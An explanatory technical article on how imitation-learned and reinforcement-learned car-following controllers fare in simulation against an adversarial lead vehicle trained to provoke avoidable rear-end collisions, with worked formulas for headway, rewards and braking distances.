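# How imitation-learned and reinforcement-learned car-following controllers hold up against a lead vehicle that tries to cause crashes

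## Car following, two ways to learn it, and what a hostile lead vehicle is

Car following means driving behind another vehicle in the same lane and adjusting speed to keep a safe gap. A car-following controller does this automatically. Engineers can write its rules by hand or train a neural network, either by having it copy recorded driving (imitation learning) or by letting it practise in a simulator and rewarding good results (reinforcement learning). Controllers of both kinds can follow ordinary traffic for hours without an accident, but that doesn't show whether they stay safe behind a car that tries to make them crash. The main experiment on this question is in Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden's *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020), referred to here as the Surrey comparison. Its trained lead vehicles caused 11,227 rear-end collisions with an imitation-learned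 controller behind them and 16 with a reinforcement-learned one.

### The task

*A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) divides vehicle control into lateral control, which is steering, and longitudinal control, which is the use of the gas and brake pedals. Car following needs only longitudinal control. The follower, which is the vehicle under test, stays in its lane behind the lead vehicle, the one directly ahead. Many times a second, its controller chooses how hard to press the gas or brake. That choice depends on the distance to the lead vehicle and the difference in speed, so longitudinal systems mostly rely on radar or lidar (laser ranging), while steering systems typically rely on cameras.

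Adaptive cruise control, which many cars already have, holds a chosen speed on an open road and a chosen gap behind a slower car. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), a report from a data-sharing partnership between car makers and the US Department of Transportation, found it on 4.7% of the study's vehicles from model year 2015 and 68.2% of those from model year 2023, counting cars built by the end of July. Its braking force is limited. Transport Canada's *Adaptive cruise control* warns drivers that they may need to brake themselves if the vehicle in front brakes sharply. Under ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the international standard, even a system that can stop the car need only try to do so within its limited deceleration. These systems rely on the human driver as a backup, but the learned followers in the Surrey comparison drove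 in a simulator with no driver to take over, so they crashed when they braked too late.

### Two measures of danger

Time headway is the distance to the lead vehicle divided by the follower's speed. With the distance d in metres and the follower's speed v in metres per second,

h = d / v

Headway is the time a follower needs to reach the lead vehicle's current position, so a follower 50 m behind at 25 m/s (90 km/h) has a headway of 2 seconds. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019) report in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* that several US training programmes consider it difficult to follow safely at less than 2 seconds, while Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9. Both followers in the Surrey comparison had a target headway of 2 seconds.

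Seconds suit the purpose better than metres because headway in seconds can be compared directly with the follower's delay in braking. Suppose both vehicles travel at speed v, the lead vehicle brakes to a standstill, and the follower brakes equally hard after a delay of τ seconds. Both need the same braking distance, but the follower first covers v × τ metres at speed v. It avoids a crash only if d is larger than v × τ, that is, if h is larger than τ.

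Time to collision takes the speed of the lead vehicle, u, into account. It is the distance divided by the closing speed:

T = d / (v − u)

If the follower drives at 25 m/s and the lead vehicle, 50 m ahead, at 15 m/s, they will collide in 5 seconds unless one of them changes speed. If the lead vehicle is at least as fast as the follower, they won't collide at their current speeds, and T is treated as infinite. Researchers disagree about how low T must be to count as dangerous. Zhu and colleagues found thresholds from 1.5 to 5 seconds in the literature but chose 7 seconds for their own controller, because a tenth of the values in their recordings of California freeway traffic were below that.

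Either time to collision or headway can indicate safety while the other indicates danger. If two cars travel at 30 m/s with 15 m between them, the time to collision is infinite because their speeds are equal, but the headway is half a second. If the lead vehicle then brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, they collide three seconds after the lead vehicle starts braking.

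A follower travelling at 30 m/s, 75 m behind a lead vehicle travelling at 12 m/s, has a headway of 2.5 seconds, which is more than any of the rules above require. Its time to collision is 4.2 seconds. If it brakes at once, a gentle 2.2 m/s² is enough to match the lead vehicle's speed before contact. If it waits three seconds, 21 m remain and it needs 7.7 m/s², which is an emergency stop on a dry road and impossible on a slippery one. Headway alone gives no reason to brake at the start. Both followers in the Surrey comparison received their own speed, the relative speed and the headway, which is enough to calculate the time to collision. How well they used the relative speed depended on what they had learned.

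### Copying a driver, or collecting reward

According to a survey by Kuutti and colleagues, engineers traditionally set a controller's parameters by hand and retuned them after simulation and field tests. This took a lot of time, and the resulting rules worked poorly in new situations. A neural network replaces those rules with a learned policy, a function from what the controller measures (the state) to what it does (the action). Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, written θ.

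Imitation learning is a form of supervised learning, that is, learning from examples that come with the right answer. A demonstrator drives, and the recording yields pairs of a state s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks*, code the action as a single number between −1 and 1, negative for the brake and positive for the gas. Training then looks for the θ that makes the policy π differ least from the demonstrator. With a squared-error loss over N recorded pairs, the quantity to minimise is

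L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (π(sₜ; θ) − aₜ)²

If the demonstrator pressed the gas to 0.20 and the policy outputs 0.25, the pair adds 0.0025 to the sum. If the demonstrator braked at −0.6 and the policy outputs 0.1 of gas, the pair adds 0.49. The formula has no term for collisions. It penalises a missed brake only where the demonstrator braked, which may be rare in the recordings. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a policy on 3.3 hours of demonstrations in CARLA, a driving simulator. The demonstrator braked in 2.0% of the training samples, so a policy that never braked would have matched the demonstrator's brake input in the other 98%.

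Reinforcement learning does without a demonstrator. The policy acts, the simulator works out what happens, and a reward function written by the designer scores the result. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, so a policy can learn to brake now to have a safer gap a few seconds later.

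Zhu and colleagues trained a car-following controller with a reward that combined terms for safety, efficiency and comfort. The safety term is log(T/7) when the time to collision T is under 7 seconds, so it is −0.7 at 3.5 seconds, −1.9 at 1 second, and falls without limit as T approaches zero. The efficiency term is highest at a headway of about 1.3 seconds. They preferred this approach to pure imitation partly because human drivers may not drive optimally. Their results give this argument some support, since the minimum time to collision fell below 5 seconds in 8% of cases for the trained follower, against 35% for the human drivers. However, those drivers were in rush-hour traffic on a single stretch of freeway, and none of the cars ahead was trying to cause a crash.

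Reinforcement learning needs far more experience than imitation learning does, so it mostly takes place in simulators.

The important difference for robustness is which states each controller encounters in training. An imitation-learned controller trains on states recorded from a demonstrator, which its own actions can't change. A reinforcement-learned controller trains on the states its own actions lead to, because accelerating or braking changes its speed and therefore the gap it measures next. If it brakes too late in training, it ends up close behind the lead vehicle, receives a poor reward there, and can try something else.

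### How small errors grow

Once in use, an imitation follower's own actions can also lead it into situations that differ from those in its training, which is called distribution shift. Suppose the lead vehicle slows from 30 to 20 m/s at 2 m/s², and the follower brakes 10% too weakly. Five seconds later it has lost 2.5 m of its gap and is still closing at 1 m/s. A careful demonstrator would seldom have been in that position, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from it. The follower's next pedal action is likely to be a bit worse, and the one after that starts from an even less familiar gap, a process researchers call compounding error.

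Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on how many mistakes an imitation-learned policy makes. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits, and a drive consists of T decisions. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number would be εT. But one mistake can take the policy into states where it errs at every remaining step, so the expected number can be as high as εT². Kieto's policy makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the expected number of mistakes in a minute is 0.12 if they have no after-effects and up to 144 if they do.

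That is a worst case, and Ross and colleagues point to problems that reach it, but the extra cost depends heavily on how easily a driver can recover. They also show that if the error rate is ε in the states the policy itself visits, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the largest increase in cost from one wrong action when the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. In steady traffic u is small because a competent driver soon restores the gap, but just before contact it includes the cost of the crash. The bound explains the appeal of training on the learner's own states, which imitation methods can also do if a demonstrator is available to label them.

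Pedals make the problem harder than this analysis suggests because they take a continuous range of values. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces compounding error to the first imitation-learned driving system in 1988 and describes it as milder when the learner picks from a discrete set of actions. For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner's error when it acts on its own can exceed its error on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves.

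Their argument starts from two possible systems, each with a demonstrator that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. There are too few recordings for the learner to tell which system it is in. Applying no control would be safe in both, though it would not be imitation, and in a simulation of one such system it led to less error than every imitator. The proof covers simple policies, which return one smoothly varying action per state, perhaps with some fixed noise. The example is deliberately difficult, and there is no particular reason to think that car following is as difficult. The paper also proves that plain imitation works well when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states, which for a follower would mean recordings with many short gaps and hard braking.

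In practice, a copied policy can drive for a long time. Kieto's drove for hours, including on routes absent from its training data, and the author saw no collisions. These were observations rather than a controlled count, and the car was alone on the road, so any unfamiliar situation it met resulted from its own driving.

The vehicle in front is a second source of unfamiliar states for a follower. In their 2021 paper, Kuutti and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to give more robust policies because the states it trains on depend on the policy itself. This is a good reason to expect less trouble from the follower's own mistakes. But manoeuvres that no lead vehicle performed in training are new to a reinforcement-learned follower too, so the argument doesn't settle how it will fare against a lead vehicle that seeks them out.

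### What the hostile lead vehicle may do

In the Surrey comparison, an adversary is a lead vehicle whose controller learns to make the follower run into it. Like any other car in front, it can only speed up and slow down. It does not tamper with the follower's sensors, inputs or software, and it has no information about the follower's inner workings. Kuutti and colleagues also limited its speed and acceleration, to keep its driving plausible and to ensure that a competent follower could avoid the collisions. A lead vehicle that could stop instantly from highway speed would cause a crash every time, which would reveal nothing about the follower.

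Attacks that perturb images or other sensor data instead alter what the controller receives. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, the adversary computes small changes to the driving agent's observations. A controller may crash under such an attack even though it responded sensibly to the false measurements. A follower that crashes behind a hostile lead vehicle received accurate measurements but chose wrongly between accelerating and braking.

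Few real drivers want to be hit from behind, so the adversary is mainly a way to search for dangerous situations that ordinary traffic produces by accident and very rarely, such as a car braking hard just as the car behind speeds up to close a gap.

The question is which kind of follower, imitation-learned or reinforcement-learned, better withstands a lead vehicle trained to make it crash. Average performance cannot answer this. Low error on recorded driving is the weakest evidence because it covers only the states the demonstrator encountered. *LaWanle* (2026), a paper on why driving models fail at simple turns, cites tests in which models that did well on recordings lost that advantage when they had to drive through safety-critical events themselves. Hours of actual driving are better evidence, but still limited. Both followers in the Surrey comparison had completed ten hours behind ordinary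 lead vehicles without a collision, and on those results the imitation follower looked safer. At 95% confidence, ten hours without a crash are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 crashes an hour. More hours would lower that bound, but only for lead vehicles that drive the way those did. An adversarial lead vehicle changes how often each situation occurs, favoring those that are too rare in ordinary traffic to affect the average much.

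## Training the two followers and testing them in ordinary traffic

The two followers in the Surrey comparison come from papers that a University of Surrey group published with Jaguar Land Rover engineers in 2019. Both learned to hold a two-second headway on a simulated highway and had their final tests in IPG CarMaker, a commercial program that models how a car responds to its pedals. But they trained on very different driving, so a difference in their crash rates may not come from the learning method.

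### The imitation follower

For *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019) recorded IPG Driver, the rule-based driver that comes with CarMaker, following a lead vehicle for about two hours. Recording 50 samples a second gave them 375,000 pairs of state and pedal action. They trained on 80% of the pairs and kept the rest to check the result.

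In the recorded driving, the lead vehicle kept between 17 and 30 m/s (61 to 108 km/h) on a dry road and never braked in an emergency. The group limited its acceleration to ±2 m/s² for passenger comfort, taking this range from an example in the textbook chapter *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*. Slowing from 30 to 17 m/s within this limit takes at least 6.5 seconds, and a driver two seconds behind can match it with gentle braking. The recordings therefore probably contain very few short gaps and little hard braking.

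The network has three hidden layers of 50 neurons and a single output, the pedal value from −1 to 1. It has about 5,400 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training with the squared-error loss took a million steps of 100 samples each, or more than 300 passes through the training data.

The final loss on the held-out recordings was 0.015. Its square root is 0.12, so a typical error was about an eighth of one pedal's full travel. This loss is an average over calm driving, so it doesn't measure how large the errors would be in an emergency.

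The papers list different inputs for the network. The 2019 paper lists the headway, the relative speed, and the follower's speed and acceleration. The Surrey comparison by Kuutti and colleagues omits the acceleration, as does *ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021), a later paper on making the same follower more robust. Yet all three papers report the same ten-hour test results, apart from rounding, so they probably describe one network, and one of the two lists is probably a mistake. This matters somewhat in practice because a network that receives the acceleration can respond differently when the car is already braking.

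### The reinforcement follower

In *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Longitudinal Control Using Advantage Actor Critic*, Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019) trained the second follower without a demonstrator, using advantage actor-critic. This method trains two networks together. The actor sets the pedals, and the critic estimates V(s), the discounted reward that the follower will collect from state s onwards.

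The actor outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² instead of a single pedal value, and the program draws the action at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. In the same situation, the follower therefore brakes a little harder on one occasion and a little more softly on another. After n decisions, the training program compares the outcome with the critic's estimate:

A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀)

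A is the advantage, the amount by which things went better than expected. Suppose the critic's estimate is 60, and the follower brakes, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state with an estimate of 61. With n = 1 and γ = 0.99, the value the group used, A is 1 + 60.39 − 60 = 1.39, and the update makes that braking more likely in that state. If the follower had pressed the gas instead and reached a state with an estimate of 55, A would have been −4.55, and the update would have made pressing the gas less likely. The actor's loss for an action a in state s is

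L = −log π(a|s) · A − βH

H is the entropy, which grows with σ², and β is 0.001. This last term slightly rewards randomness, so that the actor tries different ways of driving before settling on one.

Like the imitation follower, the actor has three hidden layers of 50 neurons, but it also has a layer of 16 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which carry information from one decision to the next. The group added this layer because learned controllers without memory tended to switch abruptly between gas and brake. In a ten-hour test, the actor with the LSTM kept a mean headway of 2.01 seconds and a minimum of 1.11 seconds. A version without it had a mean of 2.38 seconds and a minimum of 0.91 seconds, and its pedal use was visibly jerkier.

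The reinforcement follower's memory could also help in an emergency. Neither follower receives the lead vehicle's acceleration as an input, but a network with memory can infer it from the change in relative speed and the follower's own acceleration. The imitation follower handles each moment separately, so it can only react to the speed difference that has already built up. The published tests don't show whether the reinforcement follower learned to infer the lead vehicle's acceleration.

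### The headway reward and the memory of crashes

The reward has two terms, one for the headway and one for the rate at which the headway changes. The first is highest near two seconds and drops as the headway moves away from there. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) explain in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* that the second adds a small reward when the headway moves towards the target and a penalty when it moves away. A crash brings a large penalty. The 2021 paper reused this reward with another learning algorithm, and its well-trained followers collected about 7,500 points per five-minute episode. An episode has 7,500 decisions, 25 a second, so good following earns about one point per decision.

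With follower speed v, lead speed u and follower acceleration a, the headway h changes at the rate

dh/dt = (u − v)/v − ha/v

The follower in the earlier example travels at 30 m/s, 75 m behind a lead vehicle travelling at 12 m/s. Its headway is 2.5 seconds and, if it keeps its speed, falls by 0.6 seconds every second. For the first 0.8 seconds it is rewarded for moving towards the target headway, even though it is closing on the lead vehicle at 18 m/s. After that, both reward terms count against it, and if it never brakes it crashes after 4.2 seconds. The crash comes 104 decisions after the start, so the discount factor reduces the weight of the crash penalty to 35%. A large penalty still outweighs the early rewards, but the follower has to crash or come close to crashing in training before it can learn this. Zhu and colleagues' reward penalises a short time to collision directly.

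Crashes become rare as a follower improves, which makes them hard to learn from. The Surrey group kept past experience in a replay memory and trained the follower on random batches drawn from it. Few of those batches would have included a crash, so the group added a trauma memory, a separate store for the driving that led to collisions.

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) introduced the trauma memory, a separate store of crashes, in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a car to brake for pedestrians. Their replay memory held 10,000 steps and each update used 32 of them, so a single crash among the 10,000 would appear in only about one update in 300. They therefore added 10 steps from the trauma memory to each batch, which made crashes almost a quarter of the training material. The total reward settled at a high level after 2,000 episodes with the trauma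 memory but kept fluctuating without it.

The Surrey group trained with a far smaller share of crash samples, one for every 64 ordinary ones. Each sample is a sequence of 80 decisions, or 3.2 seconds of driving, so it can include the late braking as well as the collision. The group's paper doesn't compare the follower with and without the trauma memory, so the memory's effect is unclear.

### A neural network in place of the simulator

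The reinforcement follower trained for 2,500 episodes of up to five minutes, over 200 hours of driving. CarMaker can run about 20 times faster than real time, but the learning program had to send it each pedal command and wait for the new state. At full speed, up to 300 milliseconds of simulated time passed between commands, long enough for a car travelling at 30 m/s to cover 9 m. At real-time speed, the delay was 40 milliseconds. The group therefore had to run CarMaker in real time, and 200 hours of training would have taken more than eight days.

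Instead, the group trained another neural network to predict CarMaker's output. This proxy network received the follower's speed and acceleration, the road friction and the last two pedal values, and predicted the follower's speed 40 milliseconds later. It learned from 45 hours of CarMaker driving. Because it ran on the same graphics processor as the follower's networks, all the training took less than 19 hours.

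Its average speed error on validation data was 0.19%, or about 0.06 m/s at 30 m/s. In an example drive, the largest error was 0.4 m/s, near the start. If an error that large lasted five seconds, it would shift the gap by 2 m. That is small compared with a normal following distance of 60 m but could matter just before a collision. The reinforcement-learned follower trained on an approximation of the car it later drove in CarMaker, whereas the imitation follower learned from recordings made in CarMaker itself.

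### The training conditions side by side

| | Imitation follower | Reinforcement follower |
|---|---|---|
| What it learned from | IPG Driver's pedal actions | Headway reward and crash penalty |
| Amount of driving | About 2 hours | Over 200 hours |
| Source of the driving | CarMaker | Proxy network trained on CarMaker data |
| Lead vehicle's speed | 17–30 m/s | 17–40 m/s |
| Lead vehicle's normal acceleration | −2 to 2 m/s² | −2 to 2 m/s² |
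| Emergency braking by the lead vehicle | None | 3–6 m/s², about once an hour |
| Road friction coefficient | 1.0 (dry) | 0.4–1.0 |
| Inputs | Headway, relative speed, own speed; own acceleration in the 2019 paper only | Headway, relative speed, own speed, own acceleration |
| Network that sets the pedals | 3 layers of 50 neurons | 3 layers of 50 neurons, then 16 LSTM units |
| Loss | Squared error | Actor-critic loss |
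| Replay of crashes | None | One crash sample per 64 ordinary ones |

The reinforcement follower encountered roughly 200 cases of hard braking in training, assuming one emergency an hour, while the imitation follower encountered none. The papers also disagree on the lead vehicle's speed range. In the Surrey comparison, Kuutti and colleagues give 17 to 30 m/s for training both followers, but the reinforcement follower's own paper gives 17 to 40 m/s. The original paper is more likely to be right because it describes the training in detail.

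### Ten hours behind an ordinary lead vehicle

Each follower then drove for ten hours in CarMaker, in 120 episodes of five minutes. The lead vehicle performed random manoeuvres at 17 to 40 m/s, with the usual acceleration limit of 2 m/s², and made an emergency stop or slowdown at 3 to 6 m/s² about once an hour. Road friction was set randomly between 0.4 and 1.0 for each episode, and neither follower received it as an input. The reinforcement follower had trained under these conditions, but the imitation follower's training had not included the higher speeds, slippery roads or emergency braking, so the test was harder for it.

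The group also tested IPG Driver, the imitation follower's demonstrator.

| | Imitation follower | Reinforcement follower | IPG Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum headway | 1.74 s | 1.11 s | 1.05 s |
| Mean headway | 1.99 s | 2.01 s | 2.55 s |
| Minimum distance | 23.8 m | 7.8 m | 10.7 m |
| Mean distance | 57.4 m | 58.0 m | 75.2 m |
| Largest relative speed | 8.9 m/s | 7.9 m/s | 13.9 m/s |

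On average, the two learned followers drove almost identically. However, the imitation follower's minimum headway was over half a second longer than the reinforcement-learned follower's, and its minimum distance from the lead vehicle was three times as large. Kuutti and colleagues write in the Surrey comparison that these results would suggest the imitation follower was safer. It also stayed closer to the two-second target than its own demonstrator did, and its headway never fell as low as the demonstrator's. A safety system could have overridden the imitation follower by braking, but it never did.

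The minimum distance exaggerates the difference. The reinforcement follower's headway never fell below 1.11 seconds, so when it was 7.8 m from the lead vehicle it can't have been moving faster than about 7 m/s (25 km/h). A 7.8 m gap would have been an emergency at highway speed, but at 7 m/s the follower could have stopped in about 4 m by braking at 6 m/s².

The difference in minimum headway is more serious, though it depends on a single moment in each run. The manoeuvres were random, so the reinforcement follower may have faced a harder one. This reward also doesn't always lead to a low minimum. In their 2021 paper, Kuutti and colleagues trained a follower with the same reward but a different algorithm, and its minimum headway in the same kind of test was 1.53 seconds.

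The test could expose a bad controller. For comparison, the group trained a much smaller imitation network, with one layer of 10 neurons, on the same recordings. It followed well in normal traffic and on slippery roads but crashed six times in ten hours. When the lead vehicle braked in an emergency, the smaller network started to brake and then accelerated into it. The larger network handled such emergencies without having trained on any, which is evidence that it had learned more than the calm situations in its recordings.

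The tests on slippery roads are weaker evidence. Kuutti and colleagues call the imitation follower's performance in them impressive, given that it had trained only on dry roads. But even at a friction coefficient of 0.4, tyres can slow a car at about 3.9 m/s², nearly twice the deceleration needed to match a lead vehicle braking at 2 m/s². Friction becomes critical only when the lead vehicle brakes hard, so for most of the test the follower could brake much as it would have on a dry road.

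Emergencies were very rare. At one an hour, a ten-hour test would contain about ten, though the actual number would usually be between 4 and 17 if they occurred at random. In one published example, the lead vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² from 26 to 12 m/s, which takes 2.8 seconds. Ten such events would last 28 seconds, less than 0.1% of the test.

The most difficult combinations were even rarer. A third of the friction range lies below 0.6, where the road is too slippery for a car to brake at 6 m/s². If the test drew friction and braking strength evenly from their ranges, about three of the ten emergencies happened on such a road, and in about one of those three the lead vehicle also braked at more than 5 m/s².

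Ten emergencies without a crash are too few to show that a follower rarely crashes. A follower that crashed in a quarter of emergencies would still get through ten in a row about 6% of the time. At 95% confidence, either follower's crash rate could be as high as 26% per emergency.

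## Building a lead vehicle that tries to cause avoidable crashes

In the ten-hour tests, the lead vehicle braked regardless of the follower's behavior. For the Surrey comparison, Kuutti and colleagues replaced this scripted lead vehicle with a trained one, which they rewarded when the follower's headway was short. The reward determines which crashes the lead vehicle finds, and the limits on its speed and acceleration determine whether those crashes can be blamed on the follower.

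### What the adversary observes and controls

Every 40 milliseconds, the adversary receives the follower's speed and acceleration, the relative speed and the headway. These are enough to calculate its own speed and the distance between the cars. The adversary then outputs its own acceleration for the next 40 milliseconds.

Each episode lasts five minutes unless a collision ends it sooner, as in the reinforcement follower's training. At the start of each episode, the program picks a road friction coefficient at random from 25 evenly spaced values between 0.4 and 1.0. Like the followers, the adversary doesn't receive this value, so it has to learn to drive in a way that works on both dry and slippery roads.

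The follower's network doesn't change while the adversary trains, so the follower is part of the adversary's environment and ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

The reinforcement follower may be harder for the adversary to predict than the imitation follower. The imitation follower has no memory, so its pedal action depends only on quantities that the adversary also observes. The reinforcement follower's action also depends on its LSTM memory, which the adversary can't see. Kuutti and colleagues don't mention whether that follower still drew its actions at random in the adversarial test, as it did in training. Hidden memory or random actions could each make it harder to exploit, regardless of what it had learned about safe distances.

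### How the adversary learns

The training method is advantage actor-critic, which also produced the reinforcement follower. The adversary's actor has the same layout as that follower's, and its critic has two layers of 50 neurons. The critic's loss is the square of the advantage A:

L_V = A²

The actor's loss is the one used for the reinforcement follower, in which the entropy is

H = ½(log(2πσ²) + 1)

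Suppose the follower holds a steady two-second headway, which gives the adversary a reward of 0.5 per decision. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of these rewards is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. If the adversary then brakes, it still receives 0.5 because the headway has barely changed, but it reaches a state that the critic values at 58. The advantage is 0.5 + 0.99 × 58 − 50 = 7.92. The critic's loss is the square of the advantage, about 62.7, and reducing it raises the critic's estimate for the earlier state.

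The weight β on the entropy is only 0.0001, a tenth of the value used for the reinforcement follower. Raising the standard deviation σ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the actor's loss by only 0.00023, so once one way of causing crashes works, the entropy term does almost nothing to keep the adversary trying others. Finding different kinds of crash therefore requires several training runs from scratch.

The discount factor also makes the adversary somewhat favor quick rewards. Luring a follower into accelerating from 12 to 30 m/s at 2 m/s² takes nine seconds, or 225 decisions, and a reward at the end of that counts for only 10% of an immediate one. The adversary can still learn to do this, because the critic's estimates rise along the way, but quicker tactics are easier to learn.

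### What the reward pays for

The adversary's reward for each decision depends only on the headway h:

r = min(1/h, 100)

The reward is 1/h, where h is the headway in seconds, capped at 100. It is 0.5 at 2 seconds, 2 at 0.5 seconds and 100 at 0.01 seconds, when a follower at 30 m/s is 30 cm from the lead vehicle. Kuutti and colleagues added the cap because 1/h tends towards infinity as the headway approaches zero. Without it, a gap of 3 mm at that speed would give a reward of 10,000 for one decision. The critic's loss squares its errors, so a few such rewards could outweigh everything else in training.

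The reward rises smoothly as the headway shrinks, so the adversary can learn before it causes a crash. Shortening the headway from 2 to 1.8 seconds, for example, raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.56. If the adversary were rewarded only for collisions, it could drive in front of a good follower for thousands of episodes without learning which of its manoeuvres came closest to causing one.

The reward formula has no bonus for the crash itself and does not depend on impact speed. Suppose a follower is travelling at 24 m/s, 10 m behind the adversary. If it closes the gap at a steady 10 m/s, the adversary collects about 330 points by the time they touch, including 100 for the moment of contact. If it closes at 2 m/s, the adversary collects about 1,470, because the cars spend longer close together. Even after discounting, the slower approach yields about twice the reward. The adversary therefore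 has no particular incentive to seek the most violent collisions.

A crash also ends the episode, so the adversary stops earning rewards. An adversary that kept the follower half a second behind it for the full five minutes would collect 15,000 points without a collision. The number of crashes therefore doesn't fully measure how well the adversary did, and the shortest headway in each episode is a useful second measure.

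### Limits on speed and braking

Kuutti and colleagues always kept the adversary's acceleration between −6 and 2 m/s², the same limits as in the ordinary-traffic test. They tried speed ranges of 17–30, 12–30, 17–35 and 12–35 m/s. According to the Surrey comparison, both followers had trained behind lead vehicles driving at 17–30 m/s, so the other three ranges also test them at unfamiliar speeds.

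In *ARC*, Kuutti and colleagues count any collision within such limits as the follower's mistake. Strictly speaking, the lead vehicle's minimum speed of 12 m/s is enough to make every collision preventable, because a follower that never exceeded 12 m/s could never run into it. But that follower would be too slow to be useful on a highway. A fairer standard is a follower that keeps about two seconds of headway and brakes promptly when it needs to.

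Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, 60 m apart, and the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² to 12 m/s. The follower starts to brake after a delay of τ seconds and slows to 12 m/s at b m/s². Compared with a car driving at a steady 12 m/s, the lead vehicle covers an extra 18²/(2 × 6) = 27 m while slowing down. The follower covers an extra 18τ during its delay and 18²/(2b) = 162/b while braking. The difference is the distance by which the gap shrinks:

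gap lost = 18τ + 162/b − 27

This holds as long as the follower brakes no harder than the lead vehicle. At a friction coefficient of 0.4, b is about 3.9 m/s². With a one-second delay, the gap shrinks by 18 + 41 − 27 = 32 m, leaving 28 m. The follower would crash only if it waited more than 2.5 seconds, which is over 60 of its decisions. On a dry road, where it can brake harder than the lead vehicle, the same delay shrinks the gap by only about 8 m.

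The same calculation covers the other speed ranges. In each row of the table, the follower starts two seconds behind, the friction coefficient is 0.4, and the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² from the top of the row's speed range to the bottom.

| Lead vehicle's speed range | Starting gap | Gap lost with a 1 s delay | Longest delay without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 60 m | 20 m | 4.0 s |
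| 12–30 m/s | 60 m | 32 m | 2.5 s |
| 17–35 m/s | 70 m | 32 m | 3.1 s |
| 12–35 m/s | 70 m | 46 m | 2.0 s |

Even the hardest case leaves the follower two seconds to react, but this depends heavily on the lead vehicle's minimum speed. If the lead vehicle could brake from 30 m/s to a standstill at 6 m/s², the gap to a follower with a one-second delay on the slippery road would shrink by 70 m. A follower starting 60 m behind would therefore crash however hard it braked.

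The table describes a single braking manoeuvre from steady following, but the adversary has five minutes to create a more dangerous situation. Suppose it has already drawn the follower to within 20 m at 30 m/s. The same braking on the same slippery road now requires a gap of 23 m, even with a delay of only half a second, so the crash is practically unavoidable. The follower could have avoided it earlier by not getting that close. Such crashes still count as the follower's mistakes, but the mistake may come several seconds before the impact.

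The Surrey comparison doesn't include a direct check that its crashes were avoidable. A simple one would be to replay the adversary's speed over time in front of IPG Driver, the driver that the imitation follower learned from, and count how many of the crashes still happened.

The limits are slightly unrealistic because they restrict the adversary's acceleration but not how fast it changes. The adversary can go from 2 to −6 m/s² within 40 milliseconds, while real brakes take a few tenths of a second to build up force. If its brakes took 0.3 seconds, the follower in the example would keep nearly 3 m more of its gap, which rarely matters at 60 m but could determine whether a close call ends in a crash.

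### Did the slippery road also slow the lead vehicle's braking?

Braking at 6 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.61, but 9 of the 25 possible values are lower. In about a third of the episodes, the adversary was therefore allowed to brake harder than a real car could on the same road.

Neither the Surrey comparison nor *ARC* specifies whether the simulator reduced the lead vehicle's braking to match the road's friction. The adversary outputs an acceleration rather than a pedal position, so the simulator could have applied it directly, without modelling the lead vehicle's tyres. Kuutti and colleagues remark that low friction may make a collision easier to cause, but this would be true whether or not the simulator did this, because the follower would lose its ability to brake harder than the lead vehicle.

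If friction limited both cars' braking to 3.9 m/s², the gap in the worked example would shrink by 18 m instead of 32 m. A follower at its target headway avoids the crash either way, but for one that has drifted to within 25 m, the limit determines whether it crashes. Some of the crashes on slippery roads may therefore have involved a lead vehicle that braked harder than any real car could. Both followers faced the same rules, so this casts more doubt on the absolute number of crashes than on which follower crashed more.

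### When a crash is the follower's fault

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that no car can avoid every accident. A car boxed in by other cars can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. They propose a weaker requirement, based on the duty of care in tort law: a self-driving car should never cause an accident and should be careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns this requirement into numerical rules.

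For two cars in the same lane, the rules include a minimum safe distance. With follower speed v and lead speed u, it is

d = vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where ρ is the follower's response time, α the most it may accelerate during that time, b the braking it must then apply, and B the hardest braking to expect from the lead vehicle. A lead vehicle that brakes no harder than B has behaved properly. If the cars then collide because the follower was too close or braked too weakly, the follower is responsible.

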